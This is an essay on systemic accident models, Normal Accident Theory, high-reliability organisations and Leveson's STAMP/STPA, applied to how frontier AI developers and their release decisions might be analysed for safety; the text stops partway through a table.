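# Systemic accident models, safety culture and the assessment of AI risk

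## From chains of failures to whole systems

Systemic accident models explain accidents in hazardous technologies, such as aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, by the structure and condition of the organisations that build, run and regulate those technologies. Older theories instead trace a chain of failures back to one root cause. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists developed systemic models from the late 1970s onwards, as disasters such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the gas release at Bhopal (1984) and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger (1986) led investigators to look beyond operator error. A related idea, safety culture, refers to the shared assumptions, values and habits of an organisation that affect safety. AI safety researchers have since used both ideas to think about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose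 AI models.

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Anyone who investigates an accident or assesses a risk relies on one, often without noticing. The engineer Nancy Leveson pointed out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that the model influences which data investigators collect and which factors they call causes, so a narrow model restricts both.

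A loss is a harm that people want to prevent, such as death, injury or damage. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft that cannot slow down as it heads for a ramp. This is a hazard, and whether it leads to a loss depends on who or what is in the way. The distinction is useful because designers can often rule out the hazardous state even though they cannot control the weather or the bystanders.

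### Dominoes, fault trees and root causes

In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, H. W. Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of five dominoes: social environment and ancestry, the fault of a person, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each domino falls because the one before it fell. Prevention means removing one, and Heinrich told engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act or mechanical hazard. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) that Heinrich did not apply this model strictly, since he conceded that a person with faults may never act unsafely and that an unsafe act may injure nobody.

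Later chain-of-events models no longer included ancestry as a cause, but they still assumed that one failure triggers the next until the loss occurs. Leveson (2011) gives the example of a pressurised tank in *Engineering a Safer World*. Moisture corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments fly into whatever is nearby. Engineers can intervene at each link by coating the metal, making it thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages, or putting up mesh screens to catch the fragments.

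A fault tree is a branching chain of events that the analyst traces backwards from the loss. The "root cause" is the event at which the analyst stops tracing. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, gives two examples. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat together, whereas a water pump stops if either its mechanical or its electrical side fails. If the analyst has a probability for each event, they can calculate the probability of the loss. They multiply the probabilities when every branch is necessary and the events are independent. When any one branch is enough, adding the probabilities gives a rough answer.

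Chain models work well for the tank. Leveson grants that they suit losses caused by physical breakage in relatively simple systems, and they show an engineer exactly where to intervene.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason came to study accidents through everyday slips, including one of his own, when he spooned cat food into a teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his accident model to 1987, when he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched it on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent the successive defences of a nuclear plant, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese, and Reason published the version that became famous in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

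Each slice is a barrier against the hazard, and each hole is a weakness in that barrier. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people at the front line. Others are latent conditions, such as thin maintenance or poor training, which may lie dormant for years and often result from a manager's decision. Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens resident in a body. From this comparison he hypothesised that a system with more pathogens is more likely to have an accident, that people of higher rank can create more pathogens, and that an organisation can find its pathogens in advance, whereas it can hardly predict an individual slip. He concluded that safety work should focus mainly on latent conditions.

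*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) calls the model "the most popular accident causation model". It suggests two ways to improve safety, adding slices and shrinking holes, and it shifted attention from workers to management. But the model is less clear than it seems. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 questionnaire by Thomas Perneger among health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Most understood the slices and the holes, but only half read the arrow through the holes as a path to an accident, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer.

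Safety theorists dispute whether this is already a systemic model. Leveson wrote that Reason had "reinvented the domino model" with cheese in place of dominoes, a charge that Hopkins quotes and disputes. In a 2011 article, Leveson added that the model assumes independent barriers and ignores underlying causes of events other than the lack of barriers to stop them. Erik Hollnagel, another safety theorist, classed the model as "complex linear", halfway to systemic, because its latent conditions and unsafe acts add up along a line, whereas causes and effects in a systemic model act on each other. Reason disagreed and wrote, "I still think of it as a systemic model".

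Hopkins has the stronger argument about the dominoes. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier normally holds, whereas one falling domino is enough to bring down the next. In his 1997 book, Reason also traces unsafe acts back to the workplace and the organisation, and allows for accidents without any front-line error, such as the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Larouzee and Le Coze add that the critics criticised the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignored Reason's fuller versions.

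The complaint about independence is harder to dismiss. Hopkins accepts in a footnote that barriers often depend on each other, but replies that this "is not the fault of the model". That is fair to Reason's book, where one decision by senior managers can open holes in several slices. But most people know only the drawing, in which nothing connects the slices, so it is easy to assume that their failure rates can be multiplied. Hendrycks's textbook multiplies them for AI. It suggests that a further layer of defence often removes about 90% of the remaining risk, and combines three layers: training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and monitoring it for misbehaviour. The result is correct only if each layer catches the same share of the problems that got past the others as it catches of all problems. The Swiss cheese model is systemic in that it includes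 senior managers, but it offers little on how one condition weakens many barriers at once.

### What a chain leaves out

Where a chain begins depends on the person who draws it. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia. The pilot meant to steer for a radio beacon named Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, which read the letter as a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between them:

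- the pilot did not check the effect on the flight path;
- the other pilot did not verify the entry;
- the chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon;
- the computer gave no warning that the beacon it had chosen was not the nearest;
- the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate codes;
- the supplier of the charts had not told airlines about the mismatch;
- no worldwide standard covered such databases.

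Any one of them completes the chain, and the choice may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash.

The choice can also lead to deaths. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, along with the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, who had practised steering with the engines alone, landed safely. Accident investigators and the subcontractor's own engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died. According to Leveson, the recommended changes were not made because the handler had been labelled the "root cause".

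Hopkins answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that every accident has endless causes without which it would not have happened, including the victim's decision to come to work that day. Investigators sensibly pick those that somebody can control. This is reasonable, but somebody could also have controlled the baggage handler's mistake, so the test does not separate good choices from bad ones. Systemic models have the same difficulty, because an investigator who moves up from the operator to the manager, the board and the regulator must also stop somewhere. Mark Young and colleagues warned in 2004 that investigations using Reason's model could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main factor. Reason had already wondered in 1997 whether the search for remote causes had gone too far.

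Some accidents happen without any component failing, so there is no failure for a chain to start from. Leveson describes one at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did as specified. By coincidence, it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere. More reliable sensors, valves or code would not have prevented the accident, because all of them worked.

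If the specification counts as the part that failed, as a defender of chain models might argue, then "failure" covers any design decision that turns out badly. An engineer who checks the plant for what might break will still miss the problem.

The case shows the difference between reliability and safety, which many people treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. Either can exist without the other, and Leveson gives examples of both. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably while it releases toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a procedure is unreliable, but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. The two can even conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the higher pressure may do more damage.

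The core of the systemic view is that safety is an emergent property, which arises from the way parts interact and cannot be computed by adding up the parts. Leveson contrasts it with weight. An aircraft's weight is the sum of its components' weights, but its safety cannot be calculated this way because a component that is harmless in one aircraft may be dangerous in another. Leveson's own alternative, STAMP, therefore treats safety as a matter of controlling interactions.

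### Three barriers and one rushed organisation

Interactions between safety barriers can add a lot of risk that is easy to miss. In an invented example, three barriers stand between a hazard and a loss, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose the organisation is in a rush 10% of the time, and each barrier fails 10% of the time during a rush and never otherwise. Each barrier's average failure rate is still 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so an auditor who measures the barriers one at a time over a long period finds nothing wrong. But the probability that all three fail together is now 0.1 (the chance of a rush) × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. The loss is a hundred times as likely as it would be if the barriers failed independently.

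With the same numbers, adding a fourth barrier of the same kind cuts the risk by a factor of 100 if the barriers are independent, but only by a factor of 10 if the same rush affects them all. When one barrier fails, the chance that the other two are failing at the same moment is one in ten thousand if the barriers are independent, but one in a hundred in the rushed organisation, because the first failure shows that a rush is on.

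Leveson gives the realistic example of an offshore oil platform, where the same pressure may lead a builder to use inferior materials in both the foundation and the structure above it. A fault tree can include a box marked "rush", and an analyst who drew one would get the right answer. But a rush is not a component failure, so someone listing component failures has no reason to think of it. The invented figures cannot show how strongly real barriers share causes, which has to be determined from evidence.

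### How the idea reached AI safety

Several works brought this argument into AI safety in the early 2020s. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, took seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book and applied each to AI. Dobbe illustrates the lesson on reliability with predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. Engineers may correct the bias in the model's outputs according to some technical measure of fairness. But if officers still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, the arrest records go back into the training data and the bias returns. As at the English reactor, the flaw lies in how the parts interact, so testing the model alone will miss it.

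Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) discussed existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They objected to the demand that every safety project show a direct link to a specific way an AI system might fail. They argued that this demand assumes linear causality and excludes work on diffuse conditions such as safety culture and competitive pressure. Their argument follows from the systemic view, but dropping the demand also removes a check on whether the research helps at all, and claims of diffuse benefits are harder to disprove.

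Hendrycks's textbook (first edition dated 2025) turned the distinction into teaching material. It classes the Swiss cheese model and fault trees as "component failure" models and reports that safety engineers largely regard them as too simple and outdated. This overstates the agreement, because industry uses the Swiss cheese model widely and Hopkins and others firmly defend it. The book illustrates systemic causes with a crowded party where people keep spilling their drinks. The host can ask last time's offenders to be more careful, or can hire a bigger room. No one could prove that crowding caused a particular spill, but it makes every spill more likely. Hendrycks therefore recommends treating AI as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules, incentives and institutions that build and run it, and being wary of copying safety methods directly from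 rockets or power plants.

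## Complexity, tight coupling and whether accidents are inevitable

If losses can arise from interactions that nobody foresaw, careful management may not be enough to prevent them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow reached this conclusion while studying the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow wrote that such accidents are "bound to occur at some plant at some time", even at the best plants. The book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument, now called Normal Accident Theory, to chemical plants, aircraft, dams and weapons. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow explained that these accidents are "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, although they may be quite rare.

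### Perrow's grid

Perrow sorted technologies along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end, so Perrow calls the line "linear". A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, which saves energy but lets a fault in one stage affect the other. Complex systems also tend to have feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, instruments that measure things only indirectly, and processes that people do not fully understand.

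The other dimension is coupling. A system is tightly coupled if it has too little slack or time for anyone to stop a disturbance from spreading. Its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay. A university is loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers understand what is happening when it fails but may not be able to stop it.

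| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport. Central command works. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions. These need central command and local discretion at once. |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, motor vehicle agencies. Either form works. | Universities, research firms. Local discretion works. |

In systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures can combine in a way that confuses the operators and spread before they understand what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident. Component failure accidents, which people could have foreseen and prevented, are far more common.

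*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that there are too many combinations of failures for analysts to list the possible system accidents in advance. Three Mile Island had between one and two thousand valves. With a thousand valves, there are a thousand single failures to check, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Pumps, sensors and people add more combinations.

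Perrow also argued that no organisation can manage such a system well, because its complexity requires local discretion while its tight coupling requires central command. Only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, but the response must be fast and coordinated, and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Perrow found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, and saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

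### Three Mile Island, step by step

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. A leaking valve in the water purification equipment had probably stopped them, and it had leaked at least twice before. Without this water, the steam generators could not carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and halted the chain reaction. So far everything had worked as designed, but radioactive decay still produced about 6% of the earlier heat, and water had to remove it.

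Emergency pumps started, but a valve on each of their two lines was closed, perhaps since a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody noticed the other. Operators found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay did little damage in itself, but it distracted them from a worse problem. The relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, had stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to open the valve had stopped, so the operators believed the valve had shut.

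They also had no gauge for the water level in the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so there seemed to be no need for one. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit. As water escaped through the open valve, the pressure fell and the remaining water began to boil. Steam bubbles in the core pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

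Two minutes into the accident, large pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, since this makes the pressure hard to control and can damage the plant, so they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This left the core with too little water. More than a hundred alarms sounded within minutes. About an hour later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off to protect them. The leak didn't stop until 6:22 a.m., when someone closed a backup valve.

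More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them separately but were defeated by the combination. Their main error was an error only in hindsight, because they had followed their training and the available readings supported them. Tight coupling made things worse because the steam generators in this manufacturer's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with the 15 or 30 minutes Perrow gives for other firms' designs.

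### Could managers have prevented it?

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Kelley, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and proposed warning every plant with the same equipment. According to Perrow, the memo proposing this went to the customer service division and sat there for months. A colleague then met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager said there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which of the memo's two concerns he meant. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

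Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, concludes that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense and that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain it. Hopkins adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well.

Perrow knew about the memos and read them differently. The regulator received about 2,000 reports of significant events from plants every year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. Any of these might have been the warning that mattered, and only the accident showed which one it was. Some of the manufacturer's experts feared that the proposed instruction would overfill the pressuriser. Perrow reports that the new instruction did prove dangerous at another plant a few months after the accident, and that the experts then revised it to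 be closer to the old one.

Hopkins is more convincing than Perrow about Three Mile Island. Kelley's memo described an event that had already happened at a sister plant, involving a type of valve that had failed at least eleven times elsewhere. An organisation that ranked its reports by how bad the outcome could have been would probably have put this one near the top. Perrow's point about the flood of warnings is still a good one, but it shows only that sorting them is hard and expensive, not that nobody could have prevented the accident.

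### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than expected. They picked cases with good safety records, including two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power grid operators and firefighting teams, and looked for practices that might explain those records.

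Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), summarise the practices of high reliability organisations. Staff look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to experience over rank. They also duplicate important checks. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing planes, and a senior officer oversees them.

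Aircraft carriers seem to be a counterexample to Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at once. They operate under a naval chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues reply that this works because the sailor can only abort the landing, which is almost always safe because the air around a carrier is usually empty. Letting people on the spot stop an operation is therefore a good safeguard only where stopping is safe. At a busy airport, for example, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

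The same critics doubt that these cases test Perrow's theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow also gives air traffic control as an example of a system that loosened its coupling over time, and if it did, its safety record supports his theory.

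The researchers' choice of cases is a further weakness. They studied organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who never examine the plants where the same conditions led to no accident. The cases also had unusual advantages. La Porte and Paula Consolini described organisations with nearly full technical knowledge and stable processes, and they observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. A company that competes by changing its technology has none of these advantages.

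Roberts proposed a generous definition of a high-reliability organisation, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant that could fail in any second could have one catastrophe every day and still meet the definition. For this reason, Dulac and colleagues find it hard to think of an organisation that would not qualify.

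In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories on a harder case, the accidents and near misses of the US nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, Sagan found that the organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents and sometimes drew harmful lessons, because group interests and production pressures took priority over safety. Sagan also argued in 1996 that backup devices may do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown.

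Leveson and colleagues object that people can read Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or robust defences, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The near misses are ambiguous in this way, but Sagan also presents evidence that the organisations failed to learn from their errors. That evidence counts against high-reliability researchers' claim that such organisations do learn, whether or not luck prevented a detonation.

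### Testing the theory

Very few researchers have tested Normal Accident Theory with statistics. Frederick Wolf did so in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Perrow wrote that an earlier study by Wolf and a colleague had measured complexity and coupling effectively and that its results supported the theory. Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. It treated the availability of resources as an organisational factor linked to coupling and compared it with the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances. The relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.01), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this strong about once in a hundred times.

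The 2002 result is useful, but it supports Perrow less than the paper's title suggests. Accidental releases include ordinary component failures, which his theory does not claim to explain. Anyone who blamed accidents on poor management would also expect a link between resources and releases. Wolf concedes this point by suggesting that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, budget decisions can also loosen coupling, which makes the accidents that follow from it less inevitable.

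In a rougher test, Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's grid with the safety records of whole industries. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous cell but rarely crash. Refineries, chemical plants and mines have many accidents, although Leveson and colleagues say Perrow rated manufacturing and mining as lower risk. Part of this criticism fails, because Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous cell and a mine can have many accidents without any system accidents.

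Their criticism of the grid itself is stronger. It assigns each industry a single position, although engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he may have inferred some positions from how often accidents happened, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". If he did, those accident records cannot also be used as evidence for the grid.

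They also argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. High-reliability researchers treat the two as the same. Perrow defines an accident as a kind of failure, which leaves out accidents like the one at the English chemical reactor, where every part worked as specified. Because Perrow's theory is about unplanned interaction, it needs only to drop the requirement that something break to meet this objection. The objection is more serious for high-reliability theory, because duplicating parts and checks does not correct a design mistake they all share.

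It is also hard to say what would refute the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record rules out a future normal accident. Perrow did forecast in 1981 that there would be about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years, but testing this would have required first defining a near accident. Three Mile Island is still the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, which shows that the risk was lower than many people feared, though not that it was zero.

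Perrow later narrowed the theory considerably. In the 2001 article, he states that the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl, and those of the space shuttle Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, resulted from large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and so were not system accidents. He adds that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become less so. The theory is more useful for describing what makes a design dangerous than for making predictions about any particular industry.

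### Where frontier AI development falls

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that the theory implies that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI, citing Maas (2018) and Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023). But Perrow's argument requires tight coupling as well as complexity. It doesn't apply to universities, for example, because they are complex but loosely coupled. Whether it applies to AI therefore depends on how much time people have to intervene, which differs between training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it to the public. The placements below are judgements and are not based on measurements.

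Training is complex but fairly loosely coupled. Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will learn, they measure it indirectly through tests, and one error in the data or the grading can affect many of its behaviours. But a training run takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model along the way, so they can stop and restart from an earlier one. Perrow put research firms in a similar position. This slack helps only if someone notices the problem, and a flaw that no test reveals will still be there when the model goes into use.

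Internal use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, comes closest to being both complex and tightly coupled. If copies of one model write code, review it and monitor each other, they may all miss the same errors. If their code also helps to train the next model, this creates a feedback loop. Agents work faster than people can read, so coupling is tight wherever they can change shared systems without approval. The company can loosen it with isolated test environments, limited permissions and human approval for important changes, but each of these slows the work, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to remove them. Stopping an agent is usually safe, as aborting a carrier landing is, so it makes sense to let any employee do it. The exception is when an agent is halfway through changing a system that other people depend on.

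Public deployment is harder to place. One model serves a very large number of users, who are all exposed to its flaws, and Wei and Heim note that new capabilities may appear unexpectedly after release. But a shared flaw need not cause failures that spread. Many small computer systems around the world failed when the date changed to the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. A chatbot that gives bad advice to separate users resembles this case. Failures can spread among agents that move money or edit code for connected businesses, because one agent's mistake becomes another's input. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

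These positions can change. Weick argued that complexity and coupling increase during a crisis. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife when the airport was crowded and visibility was poor, and errors in communication made it even harder for the controllers to recover. An AI developer that looks loosely coupled in an ordinary week may be much more tightly coupled in the days before a major release.

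### What inevitability implies for policy

Calling an accident "inevitable" can mean very little without a time period and a rate. If the chance of an accident is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For any fixed p above zero, this approaches certainty as n grows. Over a century, the chance is about 63% if p is 1%, and about 1% if p is 0.01%. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, but a government would treat them very differently.

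The argument also holds only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of an accident would stay below 2% however long people waited. Perrow gives a reason to expect a minimum, which is that safety devices add complexity of their own. Dulac and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to redundancy, and that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts. Their reply is convincing for mature technologies but less so for frontier AI, because developers do not understand models well enough to know which simplification would help, and the systems change before anyone has much experience with them.

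Even an inevitable accident need not become a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None led to a disaster on that scale, because the wind, the time of day or the distance from homes was different. Perrow therefore recommends limiting the harm from accidents as well as preventing them, for example by making operations smaller, moving them away from people and making companies pay for the damage. He would abandon a technology only if its accidents could be catastrophic and nobody could make it simpler or less tightly coupled. He judges commercial flying "about as safe as anything risky can be", although no one can fully prevent its accidents.

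Wei and Heim draw a more modest conclusion from the theory. Since checks before release will miss some problems, governments should also collect reports of incidents and near misses afterwards. They studied nine industries and found a good model in US aviation, where the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less to fear from reporting a mistake. The proposal is sensible even if severe AI incidents are avoidable, because people would learn from near misses how to avoid them. But Three Mile Island happened in an industry that already had mandatory reporting, so an AI reporting system will also need enough skilled staff to read the reports and someone with the authority to warn every developer before the same fault appears again.

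## Safety as a problem of control

Babcock & Wilcox had information that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but did not turn the information into an instruction to the plants. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control like this one. In STAMP, a component failure leads to a loss only if the rest of the system does not keep its effects within safe limits. Leveson therefore bases the model on constraints instead of events.

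A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay out of a hazardous state. At the English chemical reactor, water had to flow to the condenser whenever catalyst flowed into the reactor, so the software should always have opened the water valve before the catalyst valve. The instructions given to the programmers did not include this rule.

### Controllers and what they believe

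A controller is anyone or anything that enforces a constraint, such as a pilot, a computer program, a manager or a regulator. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes control as a loop in which the controller gives orders, or "control actions", to a process and receives feedback about the results. The controller chooses each order by applying a decision rule to its process model, which is its representation of the process. This can be a person's mental picture or a set of values stored in a program.

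Losses can start at any point in this loop, for example with a wrong command. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. It was designed to substitute another missile when the selected one was badly placed, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew this.

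False feedback can also make the process model wrong. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect when it touched the ground. The engineers knew that unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

A correct order may also have no effect. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The pilots ordered reverse thrust to slow down, but the system did not deploy it. They assumed it had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

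Missing feedback is easy to mistake for human error. At the University of Graz in Austria, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so the pilots kept braking, and braked harder than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but Leveson and Thomas conclude that the best solution was to add the dip to the software.

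Large systems contain many of these loops, one above another. Together they form the safety control structure, the hierarchy of organizations and people that set safety constraints, give orders and receive feedback. For example, a regulator controls a company through rules and inspections, and managers control their staff through budgets and instructions. Leveson built on a hierarchical model by Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung and extended the idea of control down to the machinery. Rasmussen and Svedung's work also underlies the accident-mapping method AcciMap.

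Control requires authority over others, but they need not always obey. Air traffic controllers direct pilots, for example, but a pilot may refuse an instruction that would endanger the flight. A pilot who declares an emergency makes the controllers respond, but does not control them because he or she has no authority over them. A safety group that can stop a project is therefore a controller, while one that can only advise is a source of feedback that the person in charge can ignore.

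### Working through a release decision

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance. It has four steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical AI developer that is deciding whether to release a new model. The company has a board, a chief executive, a safety group and an evaluation team.

Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise them to list no more than about ten hazards, to describe states of the whole system instead of faults in its parts, and to avoid the word "unsafe", because the list is supposed to define what is unsafe. For this company, a short list is enough:

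- Loss 1: people outside the company suffer death, injury or serious damage.
- Loss 2: customers suffer harm because a service they depend on stops.
- Hazard 1: the public can use a model that exceeds the company's risk limits (leads to Loss 1).
- Hazard 2: a service that customers depend on becomes unavailable without warning (leads to Loss 2).

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. Hazard 1 becomes the constraint that the public must not have access to any model that exceeds the limits. If such a model is already public, another constraint requires the company to find out and restrict it in time.

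Next, the analysts draw the control structure. In this company it looks like this:

| Controller | Orders | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the risk limits; can halt all releases | A quarterly report from the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Approves, delays or restricts a model; sets launch dates and staff numbers | A one-page summary from the safety group; sales forecasts |
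| Safety group | Decides which tests a model must pass | Results from the evaluation team |
| Evaluation team | Runs the tests | The model's answers |

The drawing shows two weaknesses. The safety group can require tests but cannot stop a release, and the board learns about safety only from the chief executive, whose decisions it is supposed to check. Leveson and Thomas note that a drawing alone often reveals such problems, including people who give orders without the feedback they need or receive reports they have no power to act on.

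The third step is to list unsafe control actions, which are orders that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types: an order may be missing when it is needed, given when it is unsafe, given at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or kept up for the wrong length of time. An aircraft's automatic brake, for example, may fail to brake on landing, brake during take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking too soon.

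Each entry must describe the context in which the order is unsafe, because designers would leave out an order that was always unsafe. This context must be the true state of the system, even if the controller believes something else. Analysts assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe order even if some other protection might prevent the harm. The table gives examples for the developer, with the hazard in brackets.

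| Order | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
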